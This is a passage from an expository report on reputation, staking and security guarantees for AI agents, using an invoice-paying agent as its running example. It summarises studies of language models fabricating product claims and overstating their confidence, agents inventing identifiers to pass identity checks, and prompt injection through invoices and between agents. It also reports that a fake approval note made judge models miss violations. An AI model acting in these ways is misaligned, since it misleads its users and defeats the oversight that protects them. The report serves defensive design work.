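A theft costs an operator much less if the operator can return under a new name. If the new name earned the full $500 a month after half a year, the operator would have lost less than $3,000. Returning this way is called whitewashing, and clients can protect themselves against it by treating every newcomer with suspicion. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out the losses this suspicion causes in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

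In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get 0 each. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. If nobody can change names, players can punish whoever cheated last time, and everyone cooperates.

With free name changes, a veteran can cheat, gain an extra 1 and return as a newcomer. At α = 0.1 the veteran has a 90% chance of still being in the market next round, so newcomers must expect to do worse than veterans by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for cheating not to pay. One way to create this gap is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with veterans, who cheat them in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is then

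1 − α / (2 − α)

or about 0.95 instead of 1.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which newcomers give something up to veterans. Veterans must always do better than newcomers, and this transfer is the least wasteful way to ensure that. Starting newcomers on small jobs wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. A new invoice agent might therefore have to work cheaply for a while, however good it is.

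An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich operator may shut out a poor, honest one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then signs a new key without seeing it (a blind signature). Clients learn that the holder has no second identifier of this kind, and the intermediary cannot tell whose identifier is whose. This would answer the privacy objection to naming operators, although the intermediary could still guess who holds an identifier from the timing. The limit would also have to apply to people rather than companies, since one person can register several companies.

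### Why a reputation can fade

An operator that keeps the same name for years may also lose its reason to protect that name. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones. In the invoice agent's case, the long-lived player is the operator, and clients do not know whether it will always be honest or would cheat when cheating was profitable.

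The result rests on three main assumptions. First, monitoring is imperfect. Any outcome can follow any behaviour, so even a careful agent sometimes draws a complaint. Second, over enough jobs, the frequency of each outcome would reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour. Third, clients have only one best response to committed honesty, and a self-interested operator facing that response in a single dealing would not choose to be honest. Under these conditions, clients of a self-interested operator eventually become almost certain that it is not committed to honesty.

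Under the beta score, for example, one failure after ten clean jobs lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.846, while one failure after 2,000 clean jobs lowers it from 0.9995 to 0.9990. Cheating once barely lowers the score of an operator with a long record, so the operator has an incentive to cheat repeatedly, and the accumulated failures reveal that it cheats. With perfect monitoring, the first cheat would expose the operator, and fear of exposure could preserve its reputation indefinitely.

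The theorem does not specify when the decline happens, and a patient operator may profit from its reputation for a long time before then. Some honesty may also survive the decline, because clients can still reward good results and punish bad ones. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the clients' doubts, such as the possibility that the player's character has changed. Forgetting old jobs has a similar effect on a score. With the forgetting factor λ at 0.98, a failure always lowers a long-established agent's score by about 0.02.

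### A better reputation is also a bigger prize

A good reputation brings in business, and an operator can steal from that business. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model of this trade-off for markets where identities are easy to replace. Here are its main quantities, with illustrative values for an agent that handles up to $100,000 a month:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
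|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation level, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| M | Maturity: how much evidence supports that level, from 0 to 1 | 0.1, rising to 0.9 |
| v(F, M) | Volume of business that clients entrust to the agent | Up to $100,000 |
| θ | Share of the volume that the operator could steal | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 0.05 |
| κ_R | Cost of starting again after cheating | $10,000 |
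| κ_S | Stake, as a share of volume | To be found |
| a | Cost of tying up each dollar of stake for a month | 0.02 |

In the model's simulations, volume is proportional to √(F × M), so an operator with a good score has more to lose but could also steal more. As the invoice agent's record matures from M = 0.1 to M = 0.9, its volume grows from $30,000 to $90,000. Its monthly fees triple from $1,500 to $4,500, and the amount its operator could steal triples from $15,000 to $45,000.

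### The stake needed for one month

A stake is a deposit that the operator forfeits if someone proves misconduct, and taking it is called slashing. To find how large it should be, first compare the two choices over a single month, ignoring future income and the cost of doing the work well:

cheating: (θ − κ_S)v − κ_R

honesty: fv − aκ_S v

Subtracting the second from the first shows that cheating pays more when

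[θ − f − κ_S(1 − a)]v > κ_R

Without a stake, this becomes 0.45v > $10,000, so cheating starts to pay at a volume of about $22,000. The temptation is greatest at the maximum volume, v_max. Setting the two sides equal there gives the threshold:

κ_S = (θ − f − κ_R / v_max) / (1 − a) = (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1) / 0.98 ≈ 0.36

On $100,000 of business, the operator would have to deposit about $35,700, and either choice would then earn it about $4,300. If honest work also cost $2,000 a month to do well, the threshold would rise to about 0.38, so a stake of 0.36 wouldn't quite guarantee honesty even for one month. A fixed deposit would also become too small as the agent attracted more business, which is why Gatta and colleagues tie the stake to volume.

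### Adding future income

The full model compares everything the operator can expect to earn after each choice. Let V be the value of all its future profits if it always makes the better choice, q the quality of its work and c(q) the cost of that quality. The temptation to cheat is

[θ − f − κ_S(1 − a)]v − κ_R + βV(after cheating) − max over q of [βV(after honest work) − c(q)]

The operator cheats when this is positive. Reputation raises both the first term and the value of continuing honestly, so the temptation can go either way as an agent becomes better known. If reputations change very slowly, the direction depends on the sign of

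(θ − κ_S)(1 − β) − f + aκ_S

A positive value means that a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. Without a stake, this happens when θ exceeds f / (1 − β), that is, when the operator can steal more from each dollar of business than it would ever earn in fees by keeping that business. With θ = 0.5 and f = 0.05, this happens when β is below 0.9.

In the limiting case where honest work doesn't change reputations, the formulas can be solved by hand. Suppose a new name attracts only $1,000 of business a month. At β = 0.95, the operator stays honest at every volume without a stake. At β = 0.85, it cheats once its volume exceeds about $58,000, and a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to prevent this. That is far below the one-month figure of 36%, because an operator that cheats would also lose future fees.

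These figures are optimistic because an operator in the limiting case can never rebuild its reputation after cheating. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model on a computer and found that the approximation worked well when each period's results had a weight of 0.1%, but became inaccurate as the weight rose towards 20%. A company also cannot directly observe an operator's β. An operator in financial trouble may value next month's income much less than it did when it earned its good record.

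The model also shows why a score should not average misconduct into a long record. An operator that keeps its name and most of its reputation after a theft has less to fear than one that must start from nothing. In the simulations, forcing cheats to restart generally made cheating profitable in fewer situations. Under the beta formula, by contrast, the invoice agent would still score 0.990 after stealing $50,000.

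### What stakes cost honest operators

Honest operators have to tie up money too. At the one-month threshold, the invoice agent's operator pays about $714 a month for its capital, or 14% of its fees. Gatta and colleagues show that if capital is expensive enough (a > 1 − β), raising the stake can increase the temptation to cheat at high volumes, because it makes honest business less profitable. Under the model's assumptions, this never turns an honest operator into a cheat in the limiting case, but the researchers leave open what happens when the cost of the stake exceeds the fee.

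A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work, because the operator keeps less of the income that a better reputation would bring and so has less reason to invest in one. Gatta and colleagues proved this for operators that always stay honest, and they recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. The agent with the largest stake is therefore not necessarily the one that reads invoices most carefully.

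Slashing also depends on reliable checks. In Qazi's model, even honest suppliers sometimes fail a check and lose part of their deposits. He also points to two existing networks. Filecoin, a storage network, slashes deposits after failed storage proofs, and Helium, a wireless network, has devices verify one another's coverage. Suppliers have still carried out substantial attacks on both by faking their location or buying their own services.

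### Whether language models respond to penalties

The theory so far concerns an operator that weighs gains against losses. But the agent's language model writes the messages and chooses the actions, and it may not respond to a penalty as its operator would. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, with language models acting as merchants in a simulated marketplace.

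The researchers used product data from 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if it was not in the product's full record. They tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

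Telling the merchants to be honest had little effect. When the prompt pressed them to win at all costs, fabrication ranged from 43% to 93% across six wordings of the honesty instruction, compared with 82% to 99% without it. Only a warning that described the reputation penalty helped substantially, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

The marketplace could not see which features were false, so its penalty relied on customer complaints. With r as the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1 and D as its complaint rate, the merchant lost

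c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, forgives the complaints that even honest merchants receive. The factor λ, about 3.6 (and unrelated to the forgetting factor), makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinise their claims less. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a beta reputation score.

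To find out whether the penalty changed the merchants' behaviour, the researchers ran 30 merchants for six rounds under four conditions and repeated this over 30 simulated markets:

| Condition | Penalty | Note added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general prompt to reflect, at the same times as in D |
| C | Yes | The same general prompt |
| D | Yes | After a fall in rating, advice to watch rating and sales and reconsider recent behaviour |

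The penalty alone barely changed fabrication, which was about the same in C as in B. In D, fabrication was lower than in B by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. For these results, the note stayed in the prompt once a merchant's rating had fallen. When the note was instead removed after the rating recovered, the merchants began fabricating again.

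Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because merchants lied freely when lying had no consequences. But they also found that merchants became honest without a penalty when the note appeared in every round, which weakens that interpretation. The text of the note therefore seems to account for much of the honesty, with the penalty mainly determining when the note appears. Explaining in every prompt how lying, ratings and sales are linked was less effective and left fabrication near 50%.

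An operator still has to install such a note, and an operator that profits from false claims has no reason to do so unless the penalty reduces its income. The penalty can therefore work by changing what the operator does, even if it has no direct effect on the model.

Models respond to incentives in some settings. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of succeeding at each task and let it choose what confidence to report. The model earned a fee whenever the user gave it the task, and a bad reputation could cost it the next fee. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

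Arghal and colleagues also proved that honest reporting is not stable in their two-round game. If users believed every report, they would blame failures on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by lying. The model bluffed less than the theory predicted because it underestimated how secure its reputation was. When the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected to receive only 44% of it on average. A model that overestimated how secure its reputation was would cheat even when honesty would earn it more.

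Reputation also depends on others punishing the right agents. In experiments where people can pay to punish those who contribute little to a shared pot, punishment raises final contributions by roughly 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to punish high contributors instead, which removed the incentive to contribute, although a 32B model leaned towards punishing low contributors. If agents rate one another in the same way, the company may learn little from a bad rating about who misbehaved.

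### Errors and hijacked agents

A stake can deter an operator from stealing, but when the invoice agent misreads $500 as $5,000, the error is an accident. The operator could agree to forfeit its deposit for serious errors too, which would give it a reason to test the agent more thoroughly. But at 50 jobs a day, an honest operator whose agent made one such error in 1,000 jobs would lose its deposit about every 20 days. A smaller payment for each error would compensate the client, much as insurance does, but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

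A stake is even less use against someone who hijacks the agent. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent sends the fraudster $50,000. The operator may forfeit its $35,700 deposit and lose its reputation, but the fraudster had neither at stake and keeps the money.

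## Security guarantees for non-deterministic components

A fraudster who sends the company an invoice chooses every word of it. To be secure against fraudsters, the company needs a guarantee that covers anything a fraudster can make the invoice agent do, including things the agent has never done before.

### Why a finite record is not enough

A trust score cannot provide that guarantee, for three reasons:

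1. A security guarantee has to cover every behaviour that an attacker can induce.
2. A score summarises a finite set of past behaviours.
3. The agent can still behave in ways that its record does not contain.

Suppose one invoice agent never pays a fraudster, and another is identical except that it pays anyone who writes a certain 20-character code on an invoice. If nobody used the code on either agent's first 200 invoices, their records match, and any formula that uses only the record gives them the same score. That score cannot guarantee security, because a fraudster who knows the code can steal from the second agent.

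Someone could reject the first premise and settle for a limit on the average failure rate. The zero-failure bound provides one, but it does not limit the failure rate under attack, because an attacker can choose invoices that are more likely than average to cause a failure.

The third premise follows from how language models work. The formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token some chance of coming next, so any text is possible unless the software discards unlikely tokens or always picks the most likely one. Either restriction narrows the possible outputs for each input, but there are still far more possible inputs than anyone can test.

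Two defences can have equally clean records for different reasons. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested defences for an agent built on a DeepSeek model, including a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content and a gate that allowed a risky action only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. An attacker tried 30 scenarios over seven rounds, rewriting the attacks along the way, and never succeeded against either of these defences.

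Behind the gate, the model proposed the harmful action in 83% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With the prompt, the model still proposed it in 37% of cases, and the attacks failed only because of the model's behavior, such as leaving out details needed to carry out the action. Yin tried to make an attack succeed against the prompt and could not, so the experiment does not show that the prompt would fail. But the gate's success does not depend on the model, because the attacker cannot write to the platform's list of confirmations. The prompt also stopped the agent from completing any of 20 legitimate tasks.

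### Small error probabilities in cryptography

Cryptography also tolerates small error probabilities, so it may seem unfair to reject a trust score for having one. Suppose a bank accepts a payment order only if it carries the correct 128-bit code, computed with a secret key. An attacker without the key who makes q guesses succeeds with probability about q/2^128. At a billion guesses a second for a century, the attacker would have roughly a 1 in 10^20 chance of success.

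This bound holds against any attacker with realistic computing power, as long as no practical method beats guessing. The guarantee is conditional because that assumption could be false, but the bank can state the assumption precisely, and specialists can try for years to refute it.

The two kinds of probability also have different sources. The bank picks its key at random and keeps it secret, so an attacker cannot influence the odds. The 1.5% bound on the invoice agent's failures depends on which invoices happened to arrive, and a fraudster can choose the next one. Two hundred clean jobs do not show that finding an invoice that fools the agent takes an impractical amount of work, which is what a bound like the bank's would require.

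### What Rice's theorem says about a language model

The company might hope to prove the model safe by analysing it directly. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, can seem to rule this out. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program, including programs that use unlimited memory and may never stop. It does not show that questions about one fixed, finite model are undecidable. Such a model has a finite set of weights, accepts a limited number of tokens and does a limited amount of computation for each, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input and check every possible reply up to its maximum length.

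Testing a model on every possible input is infeasible in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A more efficient method might still prove a particular property of a particular model without trying them all.

Rice's theorem applies if an agent writes and runs its own programs with unlimited storage. No checker can correctly decide, for every such program, whether it will ever send data to a stranger. But a checker can reject any program it cannot prove safe, and a gate on the network connection can block the data without predicting what the program will do.

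### Putting the guarantee outside the model

A reference monitor is a tamper-resistant component that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts one at the point where an agent calls its tools. A monitor can guarantee that an agent obeys a policy under four conditions:

- The design assumes nothing about the model and treats it as a source of arbitrary requests.
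- Every effect on the outside world has to pass through the monitor. The invoice agent must not have its own bank password, for example.
- The monitor is deterministic, and the agent cannot change its code, its policy or the data it relies on.
- The policy refers only to things the monitor can observe, such as the amount and account number in a payment request.

Zhang's *Right to History*, which presents a tamper-evident log, makes the same assumption about the model. The design trusts only a small kernel, which rejects any action that the agent's permissions do not explicitly allow and can hold risky actions until a person approves them. It does not protect against someone with full administrator access, who could stop the kernel.

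Suppose the company's monitor allows payments of up to $500 each and $5,000 a day in total, and only to accounts on a supplier list that the agent cannot edit. Let s be the total paid so far today. The monitor allows a payment of v only if the account is on the list and

v ≤ 500 and s + v ≤ 5,000

The monitor then adds v to the total, s. The total starts each day at zero, and the monitor allows only payments that keep it at or below $5,000, so it never exceeds that limit.

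This proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds whether the agent's trust score is 0.995 or zero, even if a fraudster wrote every invoice or the operator changed the model overnight. Byzantine fault tolerance needs more than two-thirds of the replicas to be honest, but the monitor's limits hold even if every agent behind it is hostile.

A monitor that stops most violations usefully reduces risk, but it does not provide an enforced guarantee. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system for company agents, such as one that audits invoices and can ask other agents for help. An agent that receives a subtask never gains more authority than the agent that delegated it. In the paper's evaluation, agents completed 86.9% of tasks and the system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, so about one violation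 in 19 went ahead.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program run and can intervene only by stopping it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing that happens later can repair it.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this result to agents whose actions cannot be undone. An ideal gate would stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that such a gate exists only for safety properties, and only if it has enough memory to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

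| Rule for the invoice agent | Can a gate enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $500 | Yes | The request states the amount |
| No more than $5,000 a day | Yes | The gate keeps a running total |
| No payments after the company withdraws permission | Yes | The gate remembers the withdrawal |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No | It is never too late to send one |
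| Pay only for goods that arrived | Only with a reliable delivery record | The invoice itself may be false |
| Never email personal information to strangers | Only as reliably as it can recognise personal information | The rule depends on what the text means |

The gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule. Once it allows a payment, it has no way to make the agent send a confirmation, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent one. The company could adopt a stricter rule that the agent must confirm each payment before making another. A gate can enforce that, although the final payment might still go unconfirmed.

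Other rules cannot be checked by looking at one run at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free in both slots each time, so either offer is fine on its own. But the choice of slot depends on why the user is busy, so someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview.

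Each run obeys the rule on its own, so a monitor that sees one run at a time and never blocks an acceptable run must allow both. Nine language models acting as judges almost never blocked these runs when judging them step by step. When they saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the leak in all 30 tests. A simpler remedy is to give the assistant only the free and busy times, so the reason cannot affect its answer.

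### A proof that an agent stays within its declaration

The highest of Metere's four verification levels requires a machine-checkable proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to produce such a proof.

Let D be the set of capabilities that the skill declares. For the invoice agent, D might contain reading files and making payments. The trace, τ, lists in order every tool call that the model requests and every effect that the skill's scripts produce. If Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in the trace, the proof has to show that, in every session,

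Π(τ) ⊆ D

The method uses a different technique for each part of the problem.

*Static analysis* examines each script p without running it and computes a set of effects, Ê(p), that includes everything the script could do and perhaps some things it could not. If Ê(p) lies within D, the script stays within D on every input. When a script creates and runs new code, Ê(p) includes every possible effect, so the check fails. In Metere's example, the analysis finds that a script for summarising web pages writes files without declaring it.

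*Typed tool calls* cover the model. A type tells software what kind of value a function accepts. Here, the function that carries out tool calls accepts a request e only if its capability is in D:

{e | cap(e) ∈ D} → result

If a hidden instruction makes the invoice agent try to send an email, the function rejects the request, because email is not in D.

*Bounded model checking* checks every sequence of up to K requests for any that changes something in the outside world without a matching approved entry in the log. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences of eight requests. In sessions longer than K requests, the system compares effects with the log as it runs.

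Together, these checks show that nothing outside D takes effect, provided that the analysis misses nothing, the system running the skill works correctly, and no request can bypass the typed function. The theorem as written claims slightly more, because its trace also includes requests that the system refuses. A hijacked model could therefore violate the formula by asking to send an email, even if the system refused. The proof works if the trace lists only actions that take effect, which are the ones that matter for security.

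The published software also falls short of the proof. It searches scripts for known patterns, so it could miss an effect written in an unfamiliar way. It checks sequences by trying them all, which Metere considers practical for up to about eight requests. The worked example reports a check of 100 requests, but that check used a separate program, the Z3 solver.

Even a complete proof leaves some risks. The model could reveal confidential information in an ordinary message, which uses no declared capability. Someone could change a file after the system approves an action but before it carries the action out. A fraudster could trick a person into approving a request.

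A more basic problem for the invoice company is that the formula compares only the names of capabilities, so paying the right supplier $50 and paying a fraudster $50,000 both count as making a payment. The company would still need its payment limits and supplier list.

### CaMeL and the cost of separating instructions from data

Payment limits reduce what a hijacked agent can cost the company but do not prevent the hijacking. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is meant to prevent it by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design.

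A privileged model receives the user's request, but no invoices, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model processes the invoices and returns values such as the amount and account number, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The software checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

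Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's supplier list to a stranger. The program has no step for sending email, and the instruction cannot add one. A different instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. The policy has to catch that, for example by rejecting any account number that comes from an invoice instead of the supplier list.

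This separation makes agents less useful, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, with CaMeL protecting each agent. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

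Developers of competing systems have reported larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. Competitors may not have configured CaMeL as well as its own developers would, so these figures are weaker evidence about its effect on task completion than about its security.

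CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user asked the team to send a summary to a colleague, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

The first two agents handled that text as data. The coordinator then included it in a message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as trusted instructions and sent the email. The researchers proved that any system has this weakness if one agent can include the result of a tool call in its instructions to another.

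Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but multi-CaMeL's developers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

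*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL has no general proof that its labels capture every information flow. The paper describes cases where a secret affects a value by determining which part of a program runs, but the value does not receive the secret's label.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about what must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the privileged model's program before it runs. They convert the program into a finite set of states and use a model checker to examine every path through them. The company could use this method to reject any plan that pays a supplier without a later step to email a confirmation. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans, and it cannot ensure that the email system will work when the plan runs.

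### When another model does the checking

Enforcing a rule against emailing personal information requires a component that can recognise such information in ordinary text. Developers often use a language model for this, and the system's security then depends on that model.

A trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. It normally consists of predictable hardware and software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as probabilistic when it includes a language model. The researchers compare this to a processor that usually, but not always, stops data from running as code. If a judge is right 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs in the other 1%. The researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

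A judge can have a statistical guarantee under ordinary conditions. Suppose developers use past violations to calibrate it, so that the chance of an unsafe action during a task of H steps is at most δ. If an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η at each step, Ray shows that the bound becomes

min(1, δ + Hη)

With δ = 0.01, H = 20 and η = 0.2, the second term is more than 4, so the bound is 1 and the calibration no longer rules anything out.

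Increases of this size are easy to produce. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Stricter calibration can make an agent unusable. With a target of at most 5% missed violations, all 23 judges in another test had to block every request, partly because the test included only 35 violations. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests.

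A judge can still add protection if it can only refuse payments. The company could require both the deterministic monitor and the judge to approve each payment. An attacker who fooled the judge would still face the $500 limit, and the judge might catch some fraudulent payments below it. The limit is no longer guaranteed if the judge can override the monitor.

### Harm within the rules

A monitor enforces the policy someone wrote, and that policy may allow harm. If a fraudster changes the amount on a real supplier's invoice from $50 to $450, the monitor allows the payment because it goes to a listed account and is below the limit.

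Permitted actions can also combine to violate a requirement, even without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a 5G network. It could gradually lower the priority of emergency-service traffic through a series of permitted changes until the network no longer recovers within the required time. Similarly, a hospital agent could speed up several discharges, each for a good reason, and together break a rule about how long the hospital must observe its patients.

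A monitor can prevent harm that accumulates over individually permitted steps if someone states the overall limit and the monitor tracks the total. Pandey and colleagues gave a Qwen agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could reveal in total. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs.

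The monitor must also cover every agent that can contribute to the harm. If ten agents can each pay $5,000 a day, the company could lose $50,000 a day without any of them exceeding its own limit.

Policies can contain mistakes. The one used in the experiments for *Tether* (2026) had 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exceptions. Tether lets its user describe a state that should never occur, such as a secret leaving the system. It then tries to prove that no sequence of actions can reach that state under the policy, and searches for a counterexample if the proof fails. This can catch a faulty exception, but only if the user thinks to describe the bad state that the exception allows.

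No tool can do this for every kind of policy. Ray shows that if a policy uses two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether the policy would ever forbid anything. An algorithm does exist for simpler policies, such as spending limits based on totals that only rise.

The monitor also needs to check actions at a level where their meaning is clear. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that some agents work by clicking and typing in a web browser. The amount of a payment cannot be determined from clicks alone, so the company should check the request that reaches the bank.

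A rule is also useless if the agent supplies the facts that the monitor uses to enforce it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that got past identity checks by inventing user identifiers. If the company's monitor asked the agent whether a manager had approved an invoice, a hijacked agent could say yes. The monitor should look up the approval in a record that the agent cannot change.

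The monitor can have bugs. Suppose the daily limit is $5,000, and an agent that has already spent $4,800 that day submits two $200 payments at the same moment. If the monitor checks both before updating the total, it allows both, and the total reaches $5,200. Even if the monitor has no bugs, agents can find a way around it, such as the internet connection left open by mistake in the incidents Anthropic investigated.

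Monitoring the agent's actions cannot verify everything the company wants from it. A monitor can record the agent telling a supplier that an invoice is under review, but not whether the statement is honest or a way to stall. It can enforce a one-day deadline for replies, but it cannot ensure that they are helpful. The company can judge honesty and quality only from other evidence, such as test results, expert reviews and the agent's past work.

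## Using a score to decide what an agent may do

A monitor can enforce a payment limit, but the company has to choose the limit. The invoice agent's record can help with that choice once the company has used the record to estimate how much it could lose.

### The expected-loss rule

Suppose the agent saves the company $10 of staff time per invoice. Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a job, and L the amount that a failure costs. On average, using the agent is worthwhile if

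p × L < $10

The company does not know p, but 200 jobs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5%. If a failure could cost $50,000, the expected loss is up to about $740 per job, far more than the saving. If a monitor blocks every payment above $500, the expected loss is up to about $7 per job.

Dividing the $10 saving by the upper bound gives the highest cap that a record can justify:

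| Clean jobs | Upper bound on p | Expected loss if L = $50,000 | Expected loss if L = $500 | Highest justified cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $12,900 | $129 | $39 |
| 200 | 1.5% | $740 | $7 | $670 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | $75 | $0.75 | $6,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5 | $0.05 | $100,000 |

A longer record lowers the expected loss but not the worst case. After 30,000 clean jobs, the company could still lose $50,000 on the next one. With an enforced cap of $500, it can lose at most $500 on a payment, even if the record is forged.

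The rule treats a 1.5% chance of losing $50,000 like a certain loss of about $740, but a small firm might not survive losing $50,000. The company should therefore also consider how much it can afford to lose. It also needs a daily limit, because 50 payments of $500 add up to $25,000.

### Progressive Trust

Several designs adjust an agent's permissions automatically as its record changes. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives each capability its own threshold, so an agent might need a higher score to pay invoices than to read them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) raises or lowers an agent's authority based on current evidence, but never above a ceiling declared by whoever delegates the work.

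Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, sets out detailed rules for raising and lowering such a ceiling. The document is an individual Internet-Draft dated 5 September, and its model is a new employee who earns authority over time. Control software keeps a signed log of the agent's actions and computes five scores from it, each between 0 and 1:

| Score | What raises it | Half-life without new evidence |
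|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Confidence in actions that the software then permits | 60 days |
| Judgment | Asking a person for help at the right moments | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | Reaching the declared goal | 30 days |
| Precision | Rarely having to undo its own actions | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Changing its approach after a refusal | 45 days |

A new agent starts at 0.5 on every score. The software recommends raising its ceiling by one level, up to a maximum of 3, when every score has reached its threshold, draws on at least 20 sessions and is not declining. The log must also contain no strongly negative event from the past 30 days. A person must then approve the change. The 20-session minimum provides little assurance, since 20 clean sessions rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

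The software recommends a lower ceiling when a score drops below a set level or after a serious event, such as a policy violation that ends a session. Operators can let the software apply the mildest reductions automatically, but a person must approve the more urgent ones. This seems backwards for an agent that makes payments. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions immediately if its reputation drops suddenly.

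Without new evidence, each score drifts back towards 0.5. In Sato's example, a person raises an agent's ceiling from 2 to 3 after 30 sessions, when its combined score is 0.87. After 45 idle days, the combined score has fallen to 0.71, but the ceiling is still 3. The ceiling comes down only if the decline triggers a recommendation and the operator or the software acts on it.

Low scores drift upwards in the same way. An effectiveness score of 0.2 would rise to at least 0.35 if the agent did nothing for 30 days. This breaks another of Sato's rules, that a score must not rise without new evidence.

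Some of the scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the invoice agent confidently pays the wrong supplier, the software permits the payment and the agent's self-assessment score rises, as long as the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. If a manager approves a request for help in under 30 seconds, the default rule treats the request as trivial and lowers the agent's judgment score, even if the manager was in a hurry. Sato's figures are illustrative, and the draft reports no trials with real agents.

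### Missing a slow decline

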